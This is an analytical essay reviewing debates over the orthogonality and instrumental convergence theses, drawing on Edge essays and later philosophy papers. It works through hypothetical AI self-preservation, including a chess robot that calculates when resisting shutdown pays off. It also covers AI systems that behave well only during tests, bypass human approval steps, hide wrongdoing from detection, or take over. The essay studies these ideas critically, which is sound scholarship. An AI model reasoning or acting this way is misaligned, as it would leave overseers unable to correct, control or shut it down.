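Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich comes closest to rejecting the thesis. He doubts that people could control machines much more intelligent than themselves, and asks whether they could at least build the machines to act morally. In the passage that MIRI selected, he says that thinking machines "will eventually follow ethical principles". He does not want people to choose these principles, because human "self-regarding optimization" has failed to overcome crime, conflict and war. He suggests that it might be better to let machines evolve an ethics superior to ours.

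Helbing does give reasons. He argues that intelligent machines would probably learn that it is good to form networks, cooperate, take others into account and consider how their decisions affect whole systems. They would also learn that diversity helps innovation, resilience and collective intelligence.

These are mostly reasons to treat cooperation as a means. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips would also benefit from reliable suppliers, new inventions and a production system that can survive shocks. It would have reason to cooperate as long as it expected to gain more from continued dealings than from cheating. If it later learned to do everything its suppliers did, and had nothing to fear from them, it would lose that reason even though its final goal had not changed.

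To contradict the orthogonality thesis, Helbing would have to show that an intelligent machine would come to value others for their own sake, even when doing so no longer benefited it. His phrase "other-regarding" may mean this, but he does not explain how the change would happen or by what standard the machines' ethics would be superior. Near the end of his essay, he writes that ideas matter, not genes, and that it makes little difference whether people or machines spread those ideas. An ethics that served good ideas could be admirable in some respects and still give people little protection.

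In *Love* (2015), the Danish science writer Tor Nørretranders writes that "in the long run it pays much better to be unselfish". This is a claim about means, and it is compatible with almost any final goal. He comes closer to final goals when he cites economic experiments in which people cooperate when they act at once but become selfish after a few seconds' thought. If this pattern held for machines, more deliberation might make them less generous.

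But Nørretranders also predicts that thinking machines will be "illogical, intuitive and benevolent" because of how they will be brought up. He says that mammals have the greatest capacity to process information of any creatures, and that young mammals learn by trial and error while older ones care for them. In his view, love gives the young the confidence to explore, so machines will need something more like a kindergarten than a laboratory.

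This may be a good account of how a complex mind learns, but it doesn't explain why the mind would return the love it received. In mammals, that may depend on inherited dispositions that a machine would lack. Even if the kindergarten worked, the machine's benevolence would come from how people raised it. An equally intelligent machine raised differently might have quite different goals, as the thesis allows.

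Jeffery (2015), in *In Our Own Image*, argues from usefulness to the opposite conclusion. She begins with the hope that machines could be free of greed, violence and other human faults. But they would have to deal with people and with other people's machines, some of them competitors. A machine that could never hurt anyone would be open to exploitation, so owners would soon find ways to remove the restriction. Lying, cheating and stealing evolved because they gave people an advantage, and Jeffery thinks machines would probably need them for the same reason. She expects the best compromise to be the human one of being "reasonably ethical most of the time", with occasional dishonesty when nobody seems to be noticing.

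Helbing and Jeffery both ask which behaviour would succeed. They disagree because Helbing imagines a network in which everyone gains from cooperation, while Jeffery imagines rivals who can exploit the honest. Both could be right about different situations, so machines won't necessarily be kind just because kindness is sometimes useful. The same limitation applies to Wissner-Gross's claim that freedom-seeking machines should have empathy for people because understanding them helps with collaboration.

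### From understanding others to caring about them

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways in which intelligence might lead to better behaviour. An intelligent agent might treat people well because this serves its goals, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged these routes either insufficient or unlikely in highly intelligent AI systems unless people deliberately design for them.

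A lasting disposition could connect Helbing's usefulness with real concern for others. If other agents will deal with a machine only when they are sure it will never betray them, the machine might gain by rewriting its goals so that it truly cares about them. Bostrom similarly said that an agent might change its goals to make its promises credible. But this would happen only if the machine's partners could inspect its goals and had something it badly needed. A machine powerful enough to ignore people would have no such reason to change, so this route to concern is least reliable in the case that matters most.

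In *The Colossus Is A BFG*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (2015) considers whether understanding people leads to caring about them. He says that machines that work with people will have to understand human psychology, and that their designers may give them something like introspection to help them do so. He then asks whether such machines might be dangerous for the same reason as psychopaths, who are sometimes credited with understanding others too well.

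Humphrey thinks not. His reason is that dogs, which people have bred for thousands of years, now read human minds better than any other non-human animal while remaining helpful companions. He does not claim that understanding produces sympathy, but hopes that machines will turn out friendly "by arrangement". In *Will Thinking Machines Evolve To Be As Wonderful As Dogs?*, Nesse (2015) also compares thinking machines to dogs, and says that human desires are the forces that shape the machines.

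Breeding is a reasonable model for machines that people can test, compare and replace. But dog breeders have always been cleverer than their dogs and could stop breeding from those that bit, whereas a machine that understood its testers might behave well only during the test. In any case, if friendliness depends on selection by people, it does not come from intelligence, so Humphrey's essay fits the orthogonality thesis even though he never names it.

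The philosopher David Pearce, who did not write for the Edge collection, takes the link between understanding and concern more seriously. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce (2019) imagines a superintelligence with a "God-like" ability to take the perspectives of others. This ability would threaten the orthogonality thesis if nobody could fully grasp another creature's suffering without wanting to relieve it. Someone who accepts this can say that the psychopath's understanding is incomplete, because he predicts fear without knowing what it is like. But a machine with only the psychopath's kind of understanding could still be dangerous, since it could outwit people by predicting them.

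Pearce grants that the idea of a malevolent or indifferent superintelligence is not obviously incoherent. He also warns that a benevolent one might not favour human beings, and says it is unclear how it could want "omnivorous killer apes" in their present form to walk the Earth. A machine that cared equally about every creature able to suffer might object to much of what people do to animals. Proof that intelligence leads to benevolence would therefore not show that people are safe.

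The writer J. Storrs Hall makes a more hopeful argument from history in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*. He rejects the idea of a psychopathic AI that suddenly achieves universal dominance. He argues that people have become better because they have become smarter, so AIs will develop "unselfish genes" and a morality beyond that of humans. He adds that they will be free of humanity's animal heritage.

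Even if people have improved morally, their history cannot show what intelligence does on its own. The people who became smarter already had some sympathy for others, and they lived among people of roughly equal power who could punish them. Intelligence may have helped them extend that sympathy to strangers, for instance by showing them that strangers suffer in the same way. A machine free of our animal heritage could also lose something by it, since human sympathy is probably part of that heritage. Hall's argument is better evidence about a machine that starts with some concern for others than about one that starts with none.

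### Ambition and curiosity

Orthogonality would also be false if intelligence always brought a goal unrelated to kindness. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) remarks that intelligence naturally grows, and from this he predicts that thinking machines will be ambitious and hungry for both physical and computational power. If he is right, the goals machines will have are limited, but not in a reassuring way.

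Hillis supports his prediction by comparing intelligent machines to governments and corporations. People designed these organisations to serve the common good, but designed them imperfectly, and the organisations developed goals of their own. This is a good example of how hard it is to give a powerful system the intended goal. It is weaker evidence that intelligence itself produces ambition, because organisations are made up of people who already have ambitions.

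Kevin Hand, a planetary scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, tries to explain why no alien machines have arrived on Earth, given that self-reproducing probes could spread through the galaxy within a few hundred million years. In *The Superintelligent Loner*, Hand (2015) writes that people explore for resources, freedom and curiosity, but that becoming superintelligent would largely satisfy the last two. He pictures a superintelligent machine settled beside a long-lived star, running simulations "for the pure satisfaction of getting it right".

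Hand thus gives his superintelligence a final goal, understanding, and assumes that this goal comes with intelligence. He bases this on human scholars, who have rarely pushed back both intellectual and physical frontiers. But scholars who prefer a cabin in the woods have human temperaments, and many equally clever people want money or fame. A machine built to simulate the universe might behave as Hand expects, but nothing in his essay rules out a machine that runs the same simulations because they help it make paperclips.

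### Two meanings of intelligence

Some of this disagreement may be over what "intelligence" means. Bach's toolbox and Yudkowsky's "excellent planner" both involve skill at reaching a given goal. By contrast, Helbing expects an intelligent machine to reconsider how it ought to live, and Russell refuses to call a decision good if its purpose is absurd.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon turned this difference into an objection to the superintelligence argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). The claim that AI could become superintelligent and escape human control, they argued, requires "general" intelligence, the broad kind that people have. The orthogonality thesis requires "instrumental" intelligence, which is skill in pursuing goals and does not include reflection on whether they are worth pursuing. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the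 argument is invalid, and if it means the same thing in both, they thought at least one premise is false. They still accepted that instrumental AI could do serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

Häggström defended the argument in a reply the same year. The obvious defence is to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout, which fits Bostrom's narrow definition. A machine that could predict and plan better than people in science, engineering, business and politics would be very hard to control, whether or not it questioned its purpose.

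Müller and Cannon's objection then depends on whether a machine could become that capable in every field without also gaining the ability to question its final goal, and whether questioning the goal would change it. People often reconsider their aims, but they do so because of other things they already care about, as when a man gives up his career for the children he loves. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an AI needs a framework to do its own moral reasoning, and that neither an accurate picture of the world nor excellent planning supplies one. To refute the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that general intelligence brings such a framework with it, and that every sufficiently intelligent machine would end up with much the same one.

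## Whether different goals lead to the same dangerous means

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, even a harmless goal can give a machine reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. So if a machine can have almost any goal, giving it a harmless one may still not keep people safe. Omohundro says this directly in his Edge essay. Several other contributors came close to stating the thesis, and some offered reassurance that holds only if the thesis is false or the behavior it predicts is harmless.

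### Omohundro's four subgoals

In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, Omohundro (2015) explains that modern AI rests on the economic theory of "rational agents", which John von Neumann and others developed in the 1940s. An algorithm exists for finding the best action to achieve any desired outcome, but it needs so much computing power that real systems only approximate it. He expects the next generation of systems to write and improve their own software.

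He then argues that as approximately rational systems repeatedly improved themselves, most would serve their main goals better by preventing people from turning them off, acquiring more computing power and money, and copying themselves. These subgoals support one another, since money buys computing power and a system with many copies is harder to shut down. Omohundro expects systems to pursue them in harmful ways unless designers build in human ethical values.

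Omohundro still thinks people can control such systems, because even the most powerful machine must obey the laws of physics and mathematics. Citing the physicist Seth Lloyd's analysis of the universe's computing power, he says the whole universe, working as one quantum computer since the big bang, could not have discovered a hard 500-bit cryptographic key. Such a key has more than 10^150 possible values. He hopes to build secure infrastructure from tools such as post-quantum cryptography, which aims to withstand quantum computers, and smart contracts, which are agreements that a computer network enforces automatically.

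But a machine does not need to guess a key if it can trick someone into revealing it or find a flaw in the surrounding software. Omohundro partly grants this. He calls current infrastructure "woefully inadequate" and wants software that is mathematically proven to be correct and secure. Such a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and people would still have to write a specification that covered whatever a clever machine might try. He also expects military and economic arms races to push developers into deploying systems too early. He is confident that people could build the means of control, but he does not claim that they have.

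### A worked example

Omohundro used chess as his example because it seems harmless. At the 2008 conference, the roboticist Ron Arkin ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replies in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) that "even chess robots have the potential to be harmful".

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a robot's only goal is to play as many chess games as possible, and its operators plan to switch it off permanently tonight. If it keeps playing, it will play 100 games before then. It could instead spend the day copying itself to another computer, which would leave no time for chess. The copying has a 30% chance of working, and if it does, the robot will play 1,000 more games.

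Accepting shutdown gives the robot 100 games. Resisting gives it 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 games on average, so it resists. Its goal does not include survival, and it needs no fear of death to resist. In general, such a robot does better by resisting whenever *p* × *G* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that resistance works, *G* is the number of future games it would save and *c* is the number of games the robot gives up to resist.

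Changing the numbers or the goal can reverse the result.

| Situation | Games if it accepts | Games if it resists | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 100 | 300 | Resist |
| Resisting has only a 5% chance of working | 100 | 50 | Accept |
| Resisting means giving up 400 games, not 100 | 400 | 300 | Accept |
| The shutdown is for overnight repairs, but the operators will scrap the robot if they catch it resisting | 1,100 | 300 | Accept |
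| The robot values accepting shutdown as much as 500 games | 600 | 300 | Accept |

The last row shows a goal that values correction, but the designers would have to set the bonus carefully. If the robot's chance of resisting successfully rose to 90%, resistance would be worth 900 games and it would resist again. A bonus worth 2,000 games would exceed the value of the 1,000 games the robot could play if nobody wanted to switch it off, so the robot would have reason to provoke its operators into trying. Omohundro had this kind of difficulty in mind when he warned that simple proposals create complicated incentives.

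Omohundro also acknowledges that his reasoning does not apply to "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but he thinks they matter little for most real systems. A goal that the robot could finish today would also give it less reason to stay on, unless it kept checking its work, as Bostrom's paperclip machine might.

The robot must also understand that people can switch it off and have some way to respond. Ordinary chess programs choose only among moves on a board, which do not include unplugging the machine. A critical blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), reads Omohundro's argument as covering existing kinds of AI. Its objection has some force against his choice of example, but his Edge essay attributes the drives to systems that approximate rational choice and repeatedly improve themselves.

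### Tegmark, Hillis and Bongard

In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) lists eight views that he thinks distract people from serious research, and briefly answers each. To the claim that machines don't have goals, he replies that programmers give many AI systems goals to attain as effectively as possible. He agrees that AI is not inherently malevolent, but says that its goals may clash with ours, just as people who don't hate ants will still build a hydroelectric dam where there is an anthill. He adds that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, so people might lose control to machines smarter than themselves.

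These replies cover much of the superintelligence argument in a few lines, but they do not show that a clash is likely. If only a few goals led to a clash, people could choose others. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, there may be few safe goals, because most large projects need land, energy or materials that people also need. The dam is a good example, since its builders want the valley only as a means to electricity. But Tegmark says only that a machine's goals "may one day clash with yours", and does not say how many goals would.

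Hillis expects thinking machines to crave computational power, which is also on Omohundro's list, but he does not explain how it would serve their other goals. His comparison with governments and corporations is mainly about how goals drift. He remarks that no intelligent chief executive believes his company efficiently serves its shareholders, and that democracies serve corporations better than they serve individuals.

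Hillis's comparison of thinking machines to organisations could have supported the convergence thesis. A charity, an army and an oil company have very different purposes, but all three seek money and capable staff and try to avoid closure. The charity's managers may care only about feeding the hungry and still fight for their budget. Courts and governments can limit this tendency by winding up companies and abolishing agencies. Hillis notes that nearly seven billion people could not feed themselves without such organisations, even though no one fully understands or controls them. He expects thinking machines to be similar, "only more so", but a machine that no court could close down would lack one of the main restraints on organisations.

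Bongard (2015) argues in *Manipulators and Manipulanda* that the danger from machines will depend on "how much leeway we give them" in fulfilling their goals. He compares a machine that removes broken widgets from a conveyor belt, one that educates a worker who has lost his job, and one that must "survive, reproduce, and improve". He expects the first to destroy jobs, the second to create them, and only the third to threaten humanity. He thinks the third would give people very little time to learn from it.

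Bongard tells all three machines to do their task "the best way possible", so their instructions give them equal leeway. They differ in their goals, and the dangerous machine has survival as a final goal. By Omohundro's reasoning, the widget machine also has a reason to survive, because it can't remove widgets once it is switched off.

Bongard's claim is more convincing if "leeway" means the range of actions a machine can take. An arm bolted to a factory floor, with no information about anything beyond the conveyor belt, can't prevent anyone from unplugging it. The arm is safe because of these limits, and the same goal could be dangerous in a machine that could plan, use the internet and hire people. Earlier in the essay, he describes general intelligence as reaching a goal or, "failing that, keeping one's future options open". That description is close to the convergence thesis, but he does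 not return to it when he discusses danger.

### Wissner-Gross on freedom

In *Engines Of Freedom*, Wissner-Gross suggests that many kinds of intelligent-seeming behaviour may come from a drive to maximise "future freedom of action". For example, a robot holding a tool will realise that it can use the tool to change its surroundings and so reach more possible futures. He also describes wealth as "arguably just a measure of freedom".

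Omohundro's subgoals fit this picture, because a machine has no options while it is off and gains options with money and computing power. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, notes that later work on power-seeking added "optionality" to Bostrom's list of instrumental values. Optionality means reaching and holding positions from which more future goals remain achievable. Researchers who study power-seeking see it as a reason for concern, whereas Wissner-Gross expects it to make machines benign.

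One of his reasons is that unfriendly or destructive acts tend to be hard to reverse, so they reduce future freedom and are "highly unintelligent". This follows only if a machine would lose more options than it gained by harming people. Irreversible acts can also create options. A farmer who drains a marsh may never be able to restore it, but he can grow many more crops on the dry land. A machine that permanently took away people's ability to switch it off would lose very little, and it could keep acting in all the futures where they might otherwise have stopped it.

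The extra premise might be true while machines depend on people to run power stations and make spare parts. It would be much less certain once machines could do this work themselves, and Wissner-Gross does not explain why people would still be worth more to them than the resources people use.

Wissner-Gross's example of automated financial trading also counts against him. He says that markets tend to transfer wealth from less intelligent traders to more intelligent ones. If wealth is freedom, the more intelligent traders gain freedom by taking it from others. He suggests that circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply, could develop into a way of cutting AIs off from the outside world. But a machine that maximised its own freedom would have reason to disable such a device.

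Wissner-Gross's other argument is that even a selfish machine should treat people well, because doing so makes it more likely that the machine lives in a universe where higher intelligences will treat it well. This might persuade a machine that expected those intelligences to reason as it does, and so took its own behaviour as evidence of theirs. But its kindness to people would not cause higher intelligences to be kind, so a machine that considered only the effects of its actions would not be persuaded. Wissner-Gross does not rely entirely on these arguments. He also recommends, "for safety", that designers consider making machines maximise humanity's freedom instead of their own.

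### Switches and defences

In *After The Plug*, Laurence Smith (2015), who studies the environment, imagines that thinking machines have ended humanity's reign of more than 10,000 years. He has no doubt that people "would somehow manage to pull the plug" and regain control. But he thinks they might then have to relearn how to obtain food, water, shelter and transport without machines, in a world more like that of 10,000 years ago than today's.

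Smith could defend his confidence by pointing out that machines need electricity and spare parts, while people lived without either for most of their history. If people still ran the mines and power stations after a takeover, they would have considerable leverage. But machines with a reason to avoid shutdown would also have a reason to secure their power supply before seizing control, and Smith does not say how people would overcome this. The losses he describes make the problem worse, because governments might delay shutting the machines down until it was too late if doing so meant losing modern farming and transport.

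In *Fear Not The AI*, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expects any AI that can act in the physical world to first face sceptical inspectors, field trials and a period of limited use. He admits that inspection will miss some threats. Sabotage programs like Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, could mutate by chance and spread across many networks, where it would be hard to tell what the detected parts were doing. But he argues that defensive programs can also evolve, and that defenders have the advantage because people can direct this evolution, making it faster than chance mutation.

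This argument is sensible for programs that change blindly, but a machine that could plan might behave well only until the trials were over. It could also choose its own changes deliberately, so the defenders would lose the advantage Benford says they have. A defensive program capable enough to keep up with it might have its own reasons to resist shutdown. Inspectors would still have some advantages, since they could test a system many times under conditions they chose.

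In the passage that MIRI reprinted, Dietterich proposes limiting the resources that a system can give to the machines it designs. This is a more direct answer to Omohundro because it tries to keep resources from machines even if they would find them useful.

### Machines without an instinct for survival

Some contributors expected self-preservation only in machines that people had programmed to value it. Pinker, Schank and Pagel tried to reassure readers by arguing that machines lack human drives. Schneier and Knutson also doubted that machines would naturally be self-interested, but they were not trying to reassure readers.

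*When Thinking Machines Break The Law* (Schneier, 2015) begins with a program that two Swiss artists set up to spend $100 in bitcoin each week on random items from an anonymous online market. It bought mostly harmless goods, but also ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport. Schneier argues that the law works largely by punishing offenders to deter others, and he can't see how this would work with autonomous machines. He says a threat of execution will have "no meaningful effect" on a machine unless someone programs it to preserve itself.

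Schneier is right that a machine need not fear death, and nothing suggests that the shopping program could respond to threats. But a machine whose goal extends into the future could respond to them without fear. Suppose the chess robot could steal a processor that would let it play 50 extra games, but would lose 1,000 games if police caught it and shut it down. If the chance of that is 10%, the average loss is 100 games, so the theft is not worth the risk. If the robot could hide the theft well enough to reduce the chance to 1%, the average loss would fall to 10 games and stealing would be worthwhile. If the convergence thesis is true, punishment could therefore deter some machines better than Schneier expects, but it would also give them more reason to avoid detection.

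Brian Knutson, a psychologist and neuroscientist at Stanford, argues in *The Robot With A Hidden Agenda* (2015) that an automaton, which acts on behalf of its creator, might need self-interest to become an agent with its own agenda. He thinks it would need neither a human appearance nor self-awareness. An engineer could give a robot the goals of survival and procreation, let it learn what promotes them and motivate it to act on what it learned. Such a robot would reverse the order of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics by protecting itself before it helped people or avoided harming them. Knutson advises people to think twice before building one.

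*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates Omohundro's answer that nobody has to program these drives in deliberately. If so, following Knutson's advice would not be enough.

Knutson's warning still identifies an important difference between valuing survival as a means and valuing it as a final goal. The chess robot values its survival only because it helps chess get played, so it would accept destruction if a better player took its place and played more games, whereas a robot with survival as its final goal would refuse. People could therefore bargain with the chess robot in a way they could not with Knutson's self-interested one. Survival and procreation also have no obvious end, so a robot pursuing them might never have a reason to stop.

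### Later work on the thesis

Researchers still use the thesis as a starting point. *The Veto Variable* quotes Bostrom's claim that agents that do not care about survival for its own sake would still care about it "to some degree" as a means, "under a fairly wide range of conditions". The chess example shows that both qualifications matter, and several philosophers have asked how much of the thesis remains once they are taken into account.

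Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of the thesis often run together.

1. Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad thinks the case for existential risk needs the third claim, the strong version. He adds that the first claim does not even establish the second. For example, money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

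The second claim follows from the first for the chess robot because it has only one goal. Suppose it also counted an injury to a person as a loss of 5,000 games, and resisting shutdown carried a 10% chance of injuring someone. The expected loss of 500 games would outweigh the 300 it expected to gain by resisting, so it would accept shutdown. But Thorstad's comparison with humans is reassuring only if machines have similar scruples, and the orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone would not supply them.

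Thorstad therefore considers how badly training might go wrong. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visible unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys for their own sake. He accepts that such failures will continue to some degree, but says that no known example comes close to what catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems. He argues that language models understand what people want much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave moral reasons.

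That answer is some evidence that a system need not take a badly worded instruction literally, but it is weaker evidence about how a much more capable system would act during a long task where the harmful step was less obvious. A machine can also know what people value without having those values as its own goals. Thorstad partly acknowledges this problem when he notes that misaligned agents may have reason to deceive people.

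In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) supposes that an agent's desires are chosen at random, instead of asking which goals training will produce. Using decision theory, he finds that rational agents would still favour some kinds of choice over others. They would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom expected, towards preserving their own desires.

An invented example shows how random desires can produce a bias of the first kind. An agent can choose outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between outcomes C and D. It assigns each outcome a random value between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two such values, so its value is less likely to be very high. The coin toss is the best choice about 29% of the time, while A and B are each best about 35% of the time. This bias is slight and does not clearly favour resisting shutdown,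 since accepting shutdown may sometimes be the more predictable choice. Gallow's approach helps to separate a general tendency from the much stronger claim that almost every intelligent machine would behave the same way.

The bias towards preserving desires supports one of Omohundro's drives, but philosophers disagree about why an agent would have this drive. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. If the chess robot stopped caring about chess, it would not then be choosing poor means to its goal, because chess would no longer be its goal. Omohundro would reply that the robot can foresee this while it still wants to play chess, and so has reason to prevent the change. The two positions are partly compatible, since an agent could often have a reason to preserve its goals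 without being irrational whenever it gave one up. Omohundro had already allowed in 2008 that exceptional systems would want to modify their utility functions.

A more basic objection comes from Sharadin, who argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. He considers whether existing accounts can support dangerous convergence. On one of them, an action promotes a goal by making it more probable, which requires a baseline for comparison. Copying itself gives the chess robot a better chance of reaching 1,000 games than accepting shutdown does, but a worse chance than persuading its operators to leave it running. The choice of baseline hardly matters in a worked example with a fixed list of options, but it matters more for a general claim about agents whose goals and options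 nobody knows.

Formal work on power has had a similar difficulty. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem meant to show that, in a certain sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They defined power roughly as the ability to reach valuable future states. Shutdown would then be unattractive to many agents because it removes their options. Thorstad thinks such theorems still do not establish the third claim.

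Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also uses decision theory and reaches a more mixed conclusion. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that it predicts much. We cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. For example, money might help a machine build factories, while public trust might help it change laws, so the better choice depends on its goals.

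Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with complete control could have both the factories and the laws, so an observer could see why control was useful without knowing the agent's goal. If he is right, the thesis predicts little about a machine like Bongard's widget sorter but could predict a good deal about machines capable of the takeover Smith imagines.

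## Essays that answered a revolt driven by malice or ambition

Many contributors argued that people need not fear a machine takeover. They said that people want to dominate one another because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, but that computers are designed and so will have no such wish. This is a good answer to the revolt story, but it answers the superintelligence argument only if a machine has to be hostile to do harm.

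### Pinker's argument

Pinker (2015) gives the fullest version in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*. He starts from Thomas Hobbes's remark that "Reasoning is but reckoning" and from the computational theory of mind, which treats beliefs as information, thinking as computation and motivation as "a kind of feedback and control". He accepts that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, but doubts that anyone will have enough reason to pay for one.

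On this theory, machines can have goals. Even a thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. Pinker therefore argues about which goals a machine would have.

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means of attaining a goal. The goal itself comes from somewhere else.
2. Despots and serial killers have violent goals because natural selection shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate.
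3. An intelligent machine need not have anything like those circuits.
4. It therefore need not want to depose its masters or take over the world.

Pinker finds it telling that many prophets of doom never imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate.

These steps are convincing, but they show only that a machine need not seek power, and someone could still give it that goal. Pinker responds that an evil genius would have to combine a thirst for pointless murder with technical brilliance, recruit perfectly loyal and discreet accomplices, and avoid detection, betrayal and bad luck. The probabilities of these conditions multiply. With invented numbers, if the plot depended on five conditions and each had a one-in-five chance given the ones before it, it would succeed about three times in 10,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). This is a sensible way to assess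 a conspiracy, but a harmful mistake needs no conspirators and could be much more likely.

Pinker also asks why a machine would deliberately disable its safeguards, and considers only a lust for power as the reason. His own definition of intelligence suggests another. Suppose a company tells a machine to cut the company's electricity bill and requires a manager to approve every change. If waiting for approval costs money, bypassing the manager is a new means to the goal, and the machine could find it without disliking the manager.

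Pinker does mention a danger of this general kind, an AI that pursues energy so cleverly that it overrides human safety. He replies that progress is slow, so engineers will learn from each small step, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". He also expects them to apply the same common sense that went into food processors, table saws and space heaters.

This is the strongest part of his essay because it does not depend on what machines want. Engineers can learn a great deal from minor failures, but experience with table saws may be a poor guide to the machine in Pinker's example. That machine is dangerous because it is so clever at achieving its goal, and it could look for a way round its safeguards, which a saw never does.

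### Raza, Pagel and Schank

*The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* (Raza, 2015) gives evolution a larger role. Raza, founder of the website 3 Quarks Daily, says that rumours of AI enslaving humans depend on the AI having purposes of its own, and that only a fully Darwinian process can give a creature purposes. He considers two ways to build an AI.

Raza describes two ways to build an AI. One is to write programs for separate tasks and join them together, in which case the programmers would have to supply the values. The other is to work out how the brain is organised and copy it in silicon. He argues that this wouldn't reproduce human emotions, because the brain's emotional centres respond to a human body and an AI would need different things to survive. To acquire desires of its own, an AI would have to go through a long process of reproduction, variation and selection. Raza rules this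 out because he is discussing AI, not artificial life, and he concludes that people would choose the machine's values with either method.

To support his point about values, he cites people who reason perfectly well but cannot function in society because the emotional centres of their brains are damaged. These cases also give the orthogonality thesis some support, because they suggest that people can still reason well without the feelings that normally guide their reasoning.

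Raza says that since people choose the values, "we needn't worry about the AI pursuing goals that diverge from ours". This step is weak because people may choose a goal and still fail to express it, as in Yudkowsky's example of the smiley faces. Raza would also make the machine unable to change its basic imperatives, which he compares to a more comprehensive version of Asimov's laws. That would protect a goal whether or not it was well chosen.

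Raza similarly says that robot soldiers would only carry out their creators' intentions. But a landmine has no will either, and it can kill a farmer decades after the soldiers who laid it have left.

Pagel, an evolutionary biologist, thinks self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or, more accurately, to reproduce. Computers "don't mind, much less worry, about being switched off", so he expects it to be easy to teach them to cooperate. Driverless cars could travel nose to tail at high speed because none would take advantage of the others.

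He is probably right about the cars, but machines that cooperate perfectly may still share a goal that is bad for people. A fleet that minimised its total journey time might keep pedestrians waiting at the kerb all day, because every car would share that goal and none would stop to let them cross.

Pagel makes an exception for machines that had to compete for electricity or petrol to survive and could alter their behaviour. He thinks they could become self-interested and eventually as cruel as people. Omohundro also discusses survival and resources, but Pagel thinks machines would care about survival only if competition made them. In Omohundro's account, machines would protect their power supply even without rivals, because they need it for the goals they already have.

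Pagel argues that cruelty has nothing to do with intelligence, noting that some viruses "do unspeakable things to humans". The example counts against his reassurance. A virus has no malice or ambition, but it harms people because it uses their cells to make more viruses.

Schank (2015) says less about motives in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*. He tells readers not to worry that a household robot will form a union with other robots. He argues that human servants are sometimes annoying because they have human needs, which computers lack. He adds that nobody would have a reason to build such an ability into a servant.

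But the robot he describes would have to understand instructions, learn from its mistakes and find its way around a house. A robot with those abilities might work out that dealing with other robots would help it get dinner ready on time. It would not need a grievance or a specially added talent for organising.

Schank is confident mostly because he has a low opinion of the machines. When IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, one clue was about the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, a gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. Watson answered "What is a leg?" and got no credit, because the oddity was that Eyser had lost a leg. Schank concludes that Watson did not know what an oddity was. A machine this limited could not plan a takeover whatever its goals, so Schank has little reason to ask what a capable machine without human needs would do.

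### Machines that want nothing

In *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous*, the social psychologist Roy Baumeister (2015) argues that living things care what happens because life mostly seeks to sustain life, whereas a computer "doesn't care about anything". He thinks a computer could threaten people only by acting against its user's wishes, which would take something like free will. It would have to reprogram itself in flexible ways that nobody had programmed in advance. In people, he says, the agent that makes choices exists to serve their needs and wants, but a computer has no wants for such an agent to serve.

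However, a machine can follow its program exactly and still go against its programmer's wishes, because programs often fail to express what programmers want. Omohundro also argues that machines have a reason to rewrite their own software even without free will, because better software helps with the task they already have.

Baumeister ends by joking that if computers did want to go on existing, their main target would be the computer industry, since newer models make them obsolete. This is good instrumental reasoning from a final goal, survival, to a means that no programmer would have thought of. He does not apply the same reasoning to a goal that a programmer might actually assign.

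In his Edge answer, Edward Slingerland, a scholar of early Chinese thought, compares AI to "a really powerful, versatile screwdriver". He argues that motives come from natural selection, so an AI's intelligence would be "completely lacking in direction" until someone supplied one. It is people who want the living room vacuumed, and they build that want into the machine. Slingerland then asks what use an AI would have for the world if it did take over.

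Slingerland comes very close to stating the orthogonality thesis, and the instrumental convergence thesis supplies an answer to his question. The machine would use the world for whatever task people had given it, since most tasks go better with more energy and materials. A screwdriver poses no such problem because the person holding it makes all the choices, so his comparison becomes less apt as people leave more of those choices to the machine. He fears human drives combined with superhuman intelligence, by which he means people with access to powerful AI.

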